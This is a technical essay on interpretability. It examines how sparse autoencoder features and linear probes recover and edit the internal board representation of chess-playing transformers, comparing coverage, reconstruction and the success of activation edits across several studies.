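The comparison with a random model removes surface patterns that an untrained network happens to preserve, such as the move number. It does not remove patterns that a network must learn to carry forward, and a plus sign from four characters earlier, which marks check, seems to be one of these. A low score on the random model is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects the board, because the text may contain a shortcut, as it does for check but not for en passant.

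### Which training methods do best

The board scores also allow a comparison of the four training methods. Karvonen and colleagues report that standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had higher coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was comparable to that of gated SAEs, which take more compute to train. The paper is inconsistent about whether p-annealing is better than gating, describing the two as on par on the board metrics in one place and reporting "clear improvements" from p-annealing in another.

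Gated SAEs score higher on loss recovered than standard SAEs trained with p-annealing, but the standard SAEs recover the board at least as well and take less compute to train. A researcher who relied on loss recovered would choose the gated SAEs.

The metrics differ more clearly on dictionary size, since only the board scores were better with the larger dictionaries. The researchers had expected larger dictionaries to do better because they have more capacity. The extra capacity could help by making room for more of the pieces and configurations that rarely occur, which would improve the board scores without much effect on the average prediction.

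Coverage and board reconstruction were highest for SAEs near the elbow of the curve of loss recovered against L0, for strategic facts as well as pieces. The elbow is where the curve stops rising steeply and flattens, so a few active features already rebuild the activations well and adding more helps little. The best SAEs on both board metrics were therefore neither the sparsest nor the most accurate at rebuilding activations. A plausible reason is that an SAE with too few active features leaves out pieces, while one with too many spreads a fact across features that are each less precise. Researchers already tended to favour SAEs near the elbow, and these results gave direct evidence for that choice.

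Even with newer methods, good reconstruction is not a reliable sign of good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four recent types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. These percentages are not comparable with coverage, which gives partial credit and uses facts chosen by people. But in both experiments, SAEs could reconstruct their input well and still break it into the wrong features.

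Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE types on Othello-GPT. The best reconstruction score was 0.94, almost the same as the 0.95 from 2024, so the newer types have not clearly improved on the earlier result, though the two studies may average their scores differently. The comparison did not include Chess-GPT, where the 2024 scores leave more room for improvement.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also studies Othello-GPT but is more favourable to SAEs. It compares them with linear probes at each layer and finds that early layers capture fixed attributes, such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers track changes in the discs. It concludes that SAEs give a more robust and better separated picture of features that combine several elements, whereas linear probes mainly detect information useful for classification. If so, a probe's higher score on single squares doesn't make it a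 better guide to how the network organises the board.

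## Why do features recover less than probes?

A linear probe recovers the position from Chess-GPT's activations almost perfectly, while SAE features recover only part of it. Many features may represent combinations of pieces rather than single pieces. The SAE may also lose information about the board, the researchers' catalogue may divide positions differently from the model, or the choice of features may depend partly on chance. More than one of these could be true, and they call for different remedies.

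### Features for combinations

Karvonen and colleagues favour the explanation that many features detect a configuration such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. The sparsity penalty can favour such features, and a small example shows how they affect the board scores. Suppose Chess-GPT adds a vector of length 1 for the pawn and another, at right angles to it, for the knight. In 100 positions, both pieces are present in 40, only the pawn in 20, only the knight in 20, and neither in 20. Both of these dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly:

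| Features in the dictionary | Total feature strength | Active features per position | Best single F1 for the pawn | F1 for the pawn if features vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pawn; knight | 120 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pawn without knight; knight without pawn; both | 97 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty because, in 40 positions, it uses one feature of strength √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of two features of strength 1. An ordinary encoder can compute all three of its features. For example, subtracting the knight reading from the pawn reading and applying a ReLU gives 1 if only the pawn is present and 0 otherwise. The feature for both pieces activates only when the pawn is present, but it activates in just 40 of the pawn's 60 appearances, so coverage falls while board reconstruction stays perfect. If the pawn's appearances were split equally among six combinations, the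 best F1 would be 0.29.

The saving requires a third feature for the pair. If an SAE had only two features and used one for the pair, it could not reconstruct both the pawn alone and the knight alone. The Chess-GPT dictionaries have room for many combinations because they have at least 4,096 features for 768 piece-on-square facts.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this kind of merging feature composition. Their example is a single feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". They distinguish it from feature splitting, such as when features for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general punctuation feature.

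In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues, who credit the idea to Chanin and colleagues (2024), found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because another feature covered that name instead.

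Absorption can occur without spare features. Suppose White's king is on g1 in 100 positions, and a rook is on f1 in 70 of those and in no others. If one feature detects the king and another detects the rook, their total strength is 100 + 70 = 170. If one feature instead detects the king without the rook and the other detects both, the total is 30 + 70 × 1.41 ≈ 129. This still takes only two features, but the one that appears to mean "king on g1" now misses 70% of the positions where the king is there.

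The board scores fit this account. Combining features raises the score for chess pieces from 0.48 (coverage) to 0.85 (reconstruction), which closes 74% of the gap to the linear probe. With the lower pair of published figures, 0.41 and 0.67, it closes 46%. The comparison is rough because coverage weights every fact equally, while reconstruction is averaged over boards and so depends mostly on common facts. A dictionary with no feature for a black queen on h7 loses coverage but hardly any reconstruction, so some of the gap may come from rare facts rather than combinations of features.

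Splitting, absorption and composition do not easily explain two other results. Bussmann and colleagues say that these problems get worse as dictionaries grow, yet the chess SAEs with 8,192 features had higher coverage than those with 4,096. p-annealing should also encourage merging, because replacing two features of strength 1 with one of strength √2 reduces the penalty by 29% at p = 1 but by 46% at p = 0.2. Yet p-annealing raised the coverage of standard SAEs. The benefits of a larger dictionary and a better penalty seem to have outweighed any extra merging.

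A trained SAE may also fail to find the solution with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, some of which occurred only together with a "parent" feature. In a simple case with two such features, the lowest-loss solution should in theory merge them. None of the 200 SAEs merged a pair by the study's criterion, and none recovered the full set of features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly by using 12 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained.

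In those SAEs, at least 23% of the features were active on a typical input, compared with about 0.1% in the SAEs for the UCI chess GPT (14.35 out of 12,288). Plascencia's result may therefore not apply to chess, but it means the arithmetic above shows only what the penalty rewards.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent a general feature from losing cases to specialised ones. They train all the nested dictionaries at once, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

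loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the features in the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ uses those in the next, and x̂ₙ uses them all. The full loss also has a small auxiliary term. In the castling example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the king feature but not the feature for king and rook together. If the king feature were inactive whenever the rook stood on f1, the smallest dictionary would leave the king out of 70 reconstructions. The first term of the loss penalises this, so the king feature has to cover all 100 positions.

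In Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE's dictionaries ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 features. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption as how often a feature for words starting with a given letter failed to activate because a feature for a specific word had replaced it. With 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

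The evidence that Matryoshka training prevents composition is less direct. It produces features whose directions overlap less, which suggests that fewer of them share a component. Bussmann and colleagues did not study chess models, where the catalogue would allow a more direct test. If merging explains the low coverage of Chess-GPT's SAEs, a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of features and the same L0 should have much higher coverage but similar board reconstruction.

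### Information that the SAE loses

Even if no single feature represents a knight on f3, the features together may contain that information. A researcher can check this by training a supervised probe on all the features at once. The probe computes a weighted sum of the features, with positive or negative weights, so no individual feature needs to be precise.

Davis and colleagues trained such probes on the SAE features of the UCI chess GPT. They also trained probes on the raw activations at each layer and on the model's input embeddings, which contain only the current token and its place in the game. The embeddings provide a floor of 78% accuracy. The last column gives the share of the raw probe's improvement over this floor that the SAE probe keeps:

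| Layer | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE features | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 77% | none |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | none |
| 5 | 93% | 78% | none |
| 6 | 95% | 79% | 6% |
| 7 | 95% | 81% | 18% |
| 8 | 95% | 84% | 35% |
| 9 | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 88% | 67% |
| 12 | 94% | 87% | 56% |

The accuracies are rounded, so the shares are approximate. In Davis and colleagues' tables, only the layer 1 SAE probe did worse than the embedding probe, although they write that most did. The probes at layers 2 to 5 had the same accuracy as the embedding probe. The best SAE probe, at layer 10, had an F1 of 0.88, only as high as that of the raw probe at layer 3.

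Davis and colleagues suggest that the SAEs' main problem is not lost information but a poor choice of parts, which mix unrelated pieces of the position. They offer this mainly to explain why edits based on SAEs worked badly. It can't explain the low accuracy of the probes, because a probe on all the features can put the parts back together. Let w be the raw probe's weights for one option on one square. Applied to the SAE's reconstruction, the probe gives

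w · x̂ = w · (W_d f + b_d) = (W_dᵀ w) · f + w · b_d

Applying the raw probe to the reconstruction gives a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which a linear probe on the features can also compute. So the best linear probe on the features must do at least as well as the raw probe does on the reconstruction. If the best feature probe does badly, the reconstruction has lost board information that the raw probe could read from the original activations.

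Features can recover less than probes even if the reconstruction looks accurate. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original activations, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But at 0.97, the error is at least √(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 24% as long as the activation. The loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever makes activations vary most. If the board accounts for only a small part of that variation in the early and middle layers, an SAE limited to 10 to 20 active features might use them to represent other information.

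Problems with the probes may also have contributed to the gap. A probe on 12,288 features has sixteen times as many weights as one on 768 numbers, so it is easier to overfit. Davis and colleagues also converted the weights of their SAE probes into directions in the residual stream, for use in editing. This conversion could have lowered the probes' accuracy, and it is unclear whether the published accuracies were measured before or after it.

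The SAEs in Chess-GPT keep much more of the board than those in the UCI chess GPT. At layer 6 of Chess-GPT, the high-precision features alone recover the moved pieces with an F1 of 0.85 or 0.67, and a supervised probe on all the features would probably do better. At the same layer of the UCI chess GPT, the SAE probe was barely better than the embeddings, even though its accuracy also counts empty squares and pieces that haven't moved.

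The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The scores for Chess-GPT are the best from hundreds of SAEs and come only from full stops, where the position is settled. Davis and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer, and about half of the UCI model's tokens are starting squares, which come in the middle of a move. The board is also harder to read from the UCI model, whose raw probes peak at 95%, compared with over 99% for Chess-GPT.

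So the SAEs for the UCI chess GPT probably lost much of the information about the board, but this may not be true of SAEs in general. A researcher could settle the question for either model by applying the ordinary linear probe to the reconstruction x̂ and training another probe on the error x − x̂. If the SAE has discarded a knight on f3, the knight should be detectable in the error but not in the reconstruction.

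### The wrong units

An SAE could also score badly because the model stores the position in different units than the catalogue does. Kniazev and Fijalkow found a case of this in Sudoku (*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 2026), where the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. They trained an 8-layer transformer on the steps of 2.7 million solutions, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

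Kniazev and Fijalkow then trained two sets of linear probes. Probes for the digit in each cell, the obvious equivalent of a piece on a square, were at most 80% accurate, but probes for whether a digit appeared anywhere in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. When the researchers edited the activations along the second set's directions to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already present, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

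Probes for whether a digit could still go in a given cell were also perfect at layers 4 to 6. Their directions suggest that the model doesn't store these facts separately. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. Suppose those three facts have directions at right angles to each other, and the cell's direction is their sum. Two cells in the same row but different boxes then share one of three components, so their directions should have a cosine similarity of 1/3. Two cells that share a row and a box should have a similarity of 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

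A perfect probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for the fact it detects, because the probe may be adding up more basic units. In chess, the evidence for one direction per piece and square comes mainly from linear probes. Davis and colleagues found that the weights of a probe for a piece's colour and type together were roughly the sum of the weights of a colour probe and a type probe, so the UCI chess GPT may represent "a white piece on f3" and "a knight on f3" separately.

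If Chess-GPT does the same, even an SAE that found its units perfectly would score badly. Suppose 70% of the white pieces on f3 are knights. A feature for a white piece on f3 would have a precision of only 0.7 for a white knight, so board reconstruction would discard it. A feature for a knight of either colour could be discarded for the same reason. Requiring both features to be active would identify the white knight exactly, but the reconstruction rule requires only one.

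Researchers could test this by scoring the existing SAEs on two more lists, one of 128 facts about the colour of the piece on each square and one of 384 facts about its type. The Sudoku study used only linear probes, so it doesn't show that an SAE would find the rows, columns and boxes. Unlike in Sudoku, probes for the contents of single squares are almost perfect in chess, so the chess catalogue can't be as far from the model's own units as the list of cell contents was in Sudoku.

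### Different features from the same data

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different features even if everything else is the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) mention this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* as one reason to doubt that SAEs find the basic parts of a model's representations. In chess, one SAE might combine the knight on f3 with a pawn on e4, while another combines it with a pawn on d4. If both SAEs have about the same loss, training does not favor either.

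Two SAEs trained with different random starting weights might learn different features. This would not necessarily lower the board scores, since both SAEs could have the same coverage, but it would make it risky to treat a particular feature as part of how Chess-GPT works. Karvonen and colleagues do not report how many features recur when only the starting weights change.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that a model can have a fixed set of basic features even though SAEs differ. They prove that, under certain assumptions, SAEs should recover more of these features as their dictionaries grow, starting with the most common. One assumption is that the limit on active features suits the data. They illustrate the result with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for both would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take a second word to cancel the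 pavement, so separate words are more useful in the long run.

One test of the theory used two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. General features sometimes disappeared in larger SAEs, as feature splitting predicts, but returned in even larger ones.

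If the same holds for Chess-GPT, much larger dictionaries should contain more features for single pieces, and the higher coverage with 8,192 features is limited evidence of this. Researchers could also train ten SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and check which features appear in all of them. In chess, unlike in ordinary text, a program could then check whether the stable features represent single pieces and the unstable ones represent combinations.

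### The dispute over what SAEs are for

Researchers who study general language models have also found that SAEs do worse than simpler methods, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the main results in *Position*. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the activations, even when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. According to Davis and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues also argue that some earlier successes of SAEs came from comparisons with weak baselines.

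Wu and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in text. Four simple methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model directly, beat the SAE. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests start with a concept the researcher already knows. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. In one of their examples, researchers used an SAE to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers they attract. In another, features related to SAEs showed that a language model had represented the word "rabbit", which would complete a rhyme, before it started the second line of a couplet. An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can test a concept directly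 once they have found it. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may still be of little use to someone who mainly wants to detect or control known concepts.

The comparison between probes and SAEs in chess mostly concerns known concepts. To find out whether Chess-GPT represents a knight on f3, you can label some positions and train a probe, which will almost certainly detect the knight better than the best SAE feature. The chess results agree with those of Kantamneni and colleagues on this point.

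Chess also offers a partial test of discovery, because the SAE never sees the catalogue. Coverage measures how well a researcher who knew nothing about the board could find each fact as a single feature. By this measure, the SAEs did well on en passant but only moderately well on the average piece on a square. A concept outside the catalogue has no score until someone proposes an interpretation, which a program can then check against any number of games. A modest example is the feature for an opponent's knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is. The catalogue lists the two squares separately, and a researcher listing concepts in advance would probably not have thought to combine them.

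Supervised probes are unusually easy to use in chess because researchers know the board state. This may make SAEs look less useful than they are in fields where researchers don't know which labels they need. Results from chess therefore can't establish how useful SAEs are for ordinary language.

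## Can the model's board be changed through its features?

If an SAE feature represents a bishop on c1, and the model uses that feature, turning it down should make the model play as if the bishop were gone. Karvonen's edits with linear probes had this kind of effect in Chess-GPT. Davis and colleagues compared vectors from linear probes and from SAEs for deleting pieces from the UCI chess GPT's internal board. Their abstract gives a success rate of 88% for the probes and 41% for the SAEs. The model also scores 41% on this test without any edit, so the SAE edits did not improve on the baseline.

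### Deleting the piece the model is about to move

In each test, Davis and colleagues first run the unedited model on part of a game and record the square it rates as most likely to come next and the piece that stands there. In their example, the piece is White's bishop on c1, which the model would move to h6. They then run the model again on the same text while subtracting a direction for "white bishop on c1" from the residual stream. After the edit, the model's first choice is to move the knight from g1 to f3, which is legal on a board without the bishop.

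To score the edits, they introduced legal move probability mass (LMPM). For a board B, it is

LMPM(B) = sum of p(v) over every token v that can form part of a legal move on B

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. Suppose the next token is a starting square, and the model gives 60% to c1, 25% to g1, 14% to d2 and 1% to an empty square. On the real board, LMPM is 0.99. On the board without the bishop, c1 is empty too, so LMPM is 0.39. An edit that shifted all of c1's probability to g1 would raise it to 0.99.

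LMPM uses every token's probability, so it can detect an edit that makes the bishop move less likely without changing the model's first choice. But it is an average probability, so a mean of 0.888 does not imply that 88.8% of the edits worked.

Davis and colleagues ran the tests at every fifth token from the 5th to the 35th. Thirty-five tokens cover only about 17 individual moves, so the results mostly concern the opening, when the board is still crowded and many games resemble one another.

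### The vectors and their size

An edit adds a vector u to the activation x, after adjusting its length:

x' = x + η × ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ × u / ‖u‖

LayerNorm rescales an activation before part of a layer uses it. An activation of 768 numbers then has a length of about √768 ≈ 27.7, ignoring any learned adjustment. Dividing u by its length keeps only its direction, so every edit has a length of about 14 when η = 0.5.

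Davis and colleagues compared five choices of u:

| Vector | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Random | numbers drawn from a normal distribution |
| Later state | the model's own activation six tokens further into the same game |
| Linear probe | the negative of the probe's weights for that piece on that square |
| SAE probe | the negative of the weights of a probe trained on SAE features, which the SAE's decoder converts into 768 numbers |
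| Contrastive difference | the negative of the average SAE features when the piece is on the square minus the average when it isn't |

They set η to 0.5 because smaller edits had little or no effect in their trials, while values well above 5 made the model output nonsense. An earlier experiment by Davis and Sukthankar suggests that the size needs more careful tuning. They tried values of η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, using linear-probe vectors and the first 25 moves of 500 games. After the first move, a well-chosen value such as 0.3 gave an LMPM of about 0.92, but the edits worked only within a narrow range. The centre of this range at move x was approximately

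H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2 and 0.31 at move 4. A constant η of 0.5 is therefore larger than ideal for most positions, which may explain why the probe edits scored slightly lower in the later study. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that large edits do more damage later in a game because the activations then contain finer detail, which the edit can overwrite.

### The results

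Davis and colleagues ran 498,058 interventions to compare the linear probe with random vectors and later states, and another 403,848 to test the two kinds of SAE vector. These are the mean scores:

| Edit | Board used for scoring | Mean LMPM |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0.997 |
| None | without the piece | 0.410 |
| Linear probe | without the piece | 0.888 |
| SAE probe | without the piece | about 0.41 |
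| Contrastive difference | without the piece | about 0.41 |
| Later state | original | 0.550 |
| Later state | six tokens later | 0.620 |

The unedited model assigns about 60% of its probability to the piece it is most likely to move, and deleting that piece makes those moves illegal. The remaining 0.410 goes to moves that are legal with or without the piece, so it is the baseline for judging an edit. Editing with the linear probe raises the probability of legal moves to 0.888, which closes (0.888 − 0.410) / (0.997 − 0.410) ≈ 81% of the gap between the baseline and the unedited model's score on the real board. This is close to the 84% and 87% for Chess-GPT, although Karvonen counted legal moves instead of measuring their probability.

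The SAE vectors close almost none of the gap. Both give statistically significant gains over the unedited model (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the contrastive difference and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the SAE probe), but with samples this large, even a tiny difference is significant. If the 403,848 results divide equally among the unedited model and the two SAE vectors, and the scores vary as much after an edit as before, these p-values correspond to gains of only about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Davis and colleagues also consider the improvement too small to be useful.

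Random vectors of the same length as the linear probe's vectors left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. The effect of the probe edit therefore depends on its direction, not only its size. But a random vector is a weak control, because in 768 dimensions it typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. Subtracting the probe direction for a piece that isn't on the board would be a stricter control.

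Although the later state comes from the model itself, adding it made more of the model's moves illegal on both the original board and the later one. One reason may be that the edit mixes information about two positions, since it adds the later activation to the current one instead of replacing it. Davis and colleagues conclude that the later state contains too much information for this purpose and that a random vector contains too little.

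### Deleting a piece or discouraging a move

An edit could produce a high LMPM without deleting the piece. Suppose it only stopped the model from choosing c1 and left the rest of the model's board untouched. If the lost probability were shared among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, LMPM on the board without the piece would be about 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.003) ≈ 0.99, higher than the linear probe's score. Karvonen's test could partly rule this out because it used complete moves, including moves onto the vacated square, whereas LMPM scores only the next token.

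A second example from Davis and colleagues is better evidence that the edits change the board. After "e2e4 d7d5", White's pawn on e4 can capture Black's pawn on d5, and the model gives this pawn 75.8% of its probability. The researchers then rearranged Black's pawns with four probe directions:

u = (black pawn on d7) + (black pawn on e5) − (black pawn on d5) − (black pawn on e7)

This is the board after "e2e4 e7e5", where Black's pawn on e5 blocks White's pawn on e4, which has nothing to capture. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The vector contained no direction for the e4 pawn, so the edit did not directly discourage moving it. The most natural explanation is that later layers used the new arrangement of Black's pawns to determine which white pieces could move.

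After "e2e4 e7e5", human players most often move the knight from g1. The edited model strongly favored moving the d2 pawn instead, even though it was trained on human games. The edit may have changed the model's board enough to produce legal moves but not its usual move. This result comes from a single example.

In the preprint of the study, Davis and colleagues separated the results of about 286,000 edits to Black's pieces by square. Results were consistently good on most squares, but deleting a black queen from the first row worked poorly, especially on a1. The researchers suspect that this is connected to the model's trouble with promotion, since Black's pawns become queens on that row.

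### Where edits work

The preprint also reports that linear-probe edits to the input embeddings or after layer 1 had very little effect. Edits began to work at layer 2, had a substantial effect from layer 3, and became less successful after layer 7. Davis and colleagues explain that an early edit comes before the model has computed the board, while a late one comes after the model has used it. Edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, but the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, so a probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to where an edit will work.

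It is unclear which layers contribute to the overall score of 0.888. If edits at the embeddings and layer 1 left LMPM near 0.41, the other eleven layers would have to average about 0.97 to bring the mean up to that score. An average that high is hard to reconcile with the decline after layer 7. The figure may exclude the early layers or come from edits at several layers at once.

The layer results suggest one reason the SAE edits failed. At layers 3 to 7, where an edit was most likely to work, the SAE probes were little or no better than probes on the input embeddings. They became much more accurate only in later layers, where edits were less effective.

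### Did the SAE break the board into the wrong parts?

Davis and colleagues instead blame the SAE's choice of parts, which they compare to breaking the model's board into arbitrary fragments.

This could explain why a single feature would be a poor tool for deleting a bishop, but both SAE vectors combine many features. For the contrastive difference, the way the SAE divides an activation among features makes no difference once the decoder has converted the vector back into 768 numbers:

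W_d × (average f with the piece − average f without it) = average x̂ with the piece − average x̂ without it

The constant b_d cancels, leaving the difference between two average reconstructions. An SAE with meaningless features would give the same vector as one with a separate feature for every piece if their reconstructions were the same. Fragmentation alone therefore can't explain why this edit failed. Either the reconstructions had lost the piece, or a difference between averages is a poor way to delete it.

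A difference between averages also includes anything else that differs between the two groups of positions. When White has a knight on f3, for example, the game has usually lasted a few moves and White's central pawns have often moved. Suppose each fact about the board has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and 50 other facts are each 30 percentage points more or less common when the knight is on f3. The vector is then √(1 + 50 × 0.3²) ≈ 2.3 times as long as the knight's own contribution. After rescaling, the edit changes the knight about 43% as much as a pure knight vector of the same length would, and the rest of the edit changes other facts.

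Averaging the raw activations instead of the SAE features would be a simple way to test the two explanations. Karvonen changed Chess-GPT's playing strength with a vector made this way. If such a vector could delete pieces from the UCI chess GPT's board, the SAE would be the cause of the contrastive difference's failure. Otherwise, the cause would be the use of averages.

The SAE probe's weights indicate how much each feature helps to predict the piece, but the edit uses them as amounts of each feature to remove. A rare feature could have a large weight without affecting the probe's accuracy much, and its direction would then make up a large part of the edit. Even with a perfect probe, converting the weights into an edit might change the direction. As shown earlier, reading the reconstruction with a raw probe w is equivalent to giving the features the weights W_dᵀw. Converting these weights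 back with the decoder gives W_d W_dᵀ w, which usually points in a different direction from w.

Davis and colleagues also did not report which facts individual features combined, so the evidence does not establish fragmentation as the main cause.

### Why a good probe can be a poor editing tool

The best direction for reading a piece from an activation may not be the best one for deleting it. A direction used for reading has to separate positions with the piece from positions without it, while one used for deletion has to match what the model added to represent the piece. Suppose a knight on f3 adds 1 to each of two numbers in the activation, and the second number also varies for unrelated reasons. The best probe uses the direction (1, 0), which ignores the noisy second number. Subtracting this direction removes the knight from the first number but leaves it in the second, where a later layer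 may still use it. Subtracting (1, 1) would remove the knight completely, but this direction would make a worse probe because it also picks up the noise.

According to an abstract from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, linear probes can also exploit spurious correlations and lack selectivity. For instance, a probe for a king on g1 might partly rely on the rook that usually stands on f1 after castling. Subtracting the probe's direction would then weaken the model's representation of the rook too. The linear probes for the UCI chess GPT worked well for interventions despite these risks, but their accuracy alone could not have guaranteed that.

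### Edits that nobody compared

The study did not test the simplest SAE edit, which is to find one feature that reliably detects the bishop on c1 and switch it off:

x' = x − f_j d_j

Here f_j is the feature's current strength and d_j is its direction in the decoder. This edit removes exactly what the SAE attributed to the feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. It needs no η because the feature's strength determines the size of the edit. If the feature represented a bishop and a pawn together, the researcher would also have to switch on a feature for the pawn alone. Davis and colleagues instead built each vector from all the features at once, so their results don't rule out that some individual features would work.

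They also used the same size, η = 0.5, for every method. Davis and Sukthankar found the narrow range for linear-probe vectors, and the best size for an SAE vector could be different. A fairer comparison would tune η separately for each method on one set of games and then score the edits on another. Repeating the test with the Chess-GPT SAEs would also be worthwhile, since their features recover much more of the board than those of the UCI chess GPT.

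There is evidence from another chess network that single features can affect the output predictably. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of individual features in Leela Chess Zero and measured the effect on the probabilities of moves, such as a queen capture on h7. For ten features drawn at random from the 100 with the most significant effects, the change in the output was nearly proportional to the change in the feature, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. But these features were selected from those with large effects, and Leela Chess Zero receives the board as input, so the result doesn't show that a feature can delete a piece from a board that the network has inferred from moves.

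### Steering Maia-2

SAE features worked better in an experiment with a different aim. Jiao and colleagues studied why Maia-2, which imitates human players of different strengths, blunders when given a low rating. The model's input includes twelve 8×8 grids for the pieces and six more for whose turn it is, castling rights and en passant. It also receives a rating band for each player, with the lowest band below 1100 and the highest at 2000 and above.

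The researchers collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move from some higher rating upward. They trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, so Maia-2 seems to represent these facts even when it plays badly. This suggests that a low rating changes how the network uses them.

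To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the output of the MLP in the second of Maia-2's two transformer blocks. For each concept, they took between 1 and 20 of the best-matching features and multiplied their strengths by a factor α between 2 and 20. The decoder turned the result into a new MLP output, which replaced the original. They chose the number of features and the factor on training positions, separately for each concept and rating, and then measured how often Maia-2 chose the best move in other positions:

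| Rating | No change | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Below 1200, amplifying the concept features gave 41% of the improvement from retraining the output layer, the final step that converts activations into moves. Retraining left the rest of the network unchanged, so the information needed for better moves was already in its activations. But the researchers trained a separate output layer for each concept, using the best moves as labels, which gave retraining a large advantage over amplification, which only strengthens existing features.

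The random features are a weaker control than they appear. Most SAE features are zero on any given input, and multiplying zero by 20 has no effect, so amplifying random features may have changed very little. The concept features were probably active, because every test position contained the concept. Amplifying active features for unrelated concepts would be a better control.

The choice of positions also favoured the method. Jiao and colleagues tested a concept only in positions where the best move dealt with it and the blunder did not. For a threatened piece, for example, the best move had to defend the piece or move it away. Amplifying the concept could help in these positions and still make Maia-2 play worse in others, where the threat is a distraction.

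Unlike the edits to the UCI chess GPT, this experiment did not try to change the position that the network represents. Maia-2 receives the true position as input, and success meant finding the best move in that position, not a legal move in an altered one. Multiplying a feature can't activate it if its strength is zero, so the method mostly strengthened features for facts that were already true. Probes trained before the steering were on average only 0.86 percentage points more accurate afterwards, so the steering hardly changed which concepts they could detect. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the features influence how Maia-2 uses the information it has about a position, though they don't claim that this is the only way a rating affects its play.

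Steering had a similar effect on move choice in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network. The study used "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network replaces the first move of the solution with another, usually quiet, move. Steering towards aggressive play at layer 2 recovered 240 of these puzzles. The probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer.

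## How does the model work out the board from the moves?

Editing experiments show that chess models use an internal board, but they don't show how the models compute it. An ordinary chess program stores the position and updates it after every move. A transformer can't do this, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers and can draw only on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens.

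### What the notation leaves out

Suppose a game in UCI notation begins "e2e4 d7d5 e4d5". To work out what stands on d5, you have to trace the moves backwards. The last piece to reach d5 came from e4, the last piece to reach e4 came from e2, and a white pawn starts on e2. So d5 now holds a white pawn, although none of the tokens includes a piece type or colour. The trace has one step for every move the piece has made, and dozens of other moves may come between two steps. This may be why Toshniwal and colleagues found that their chess models needed attention to the entire game and did significantly worse when that attention was approximated.

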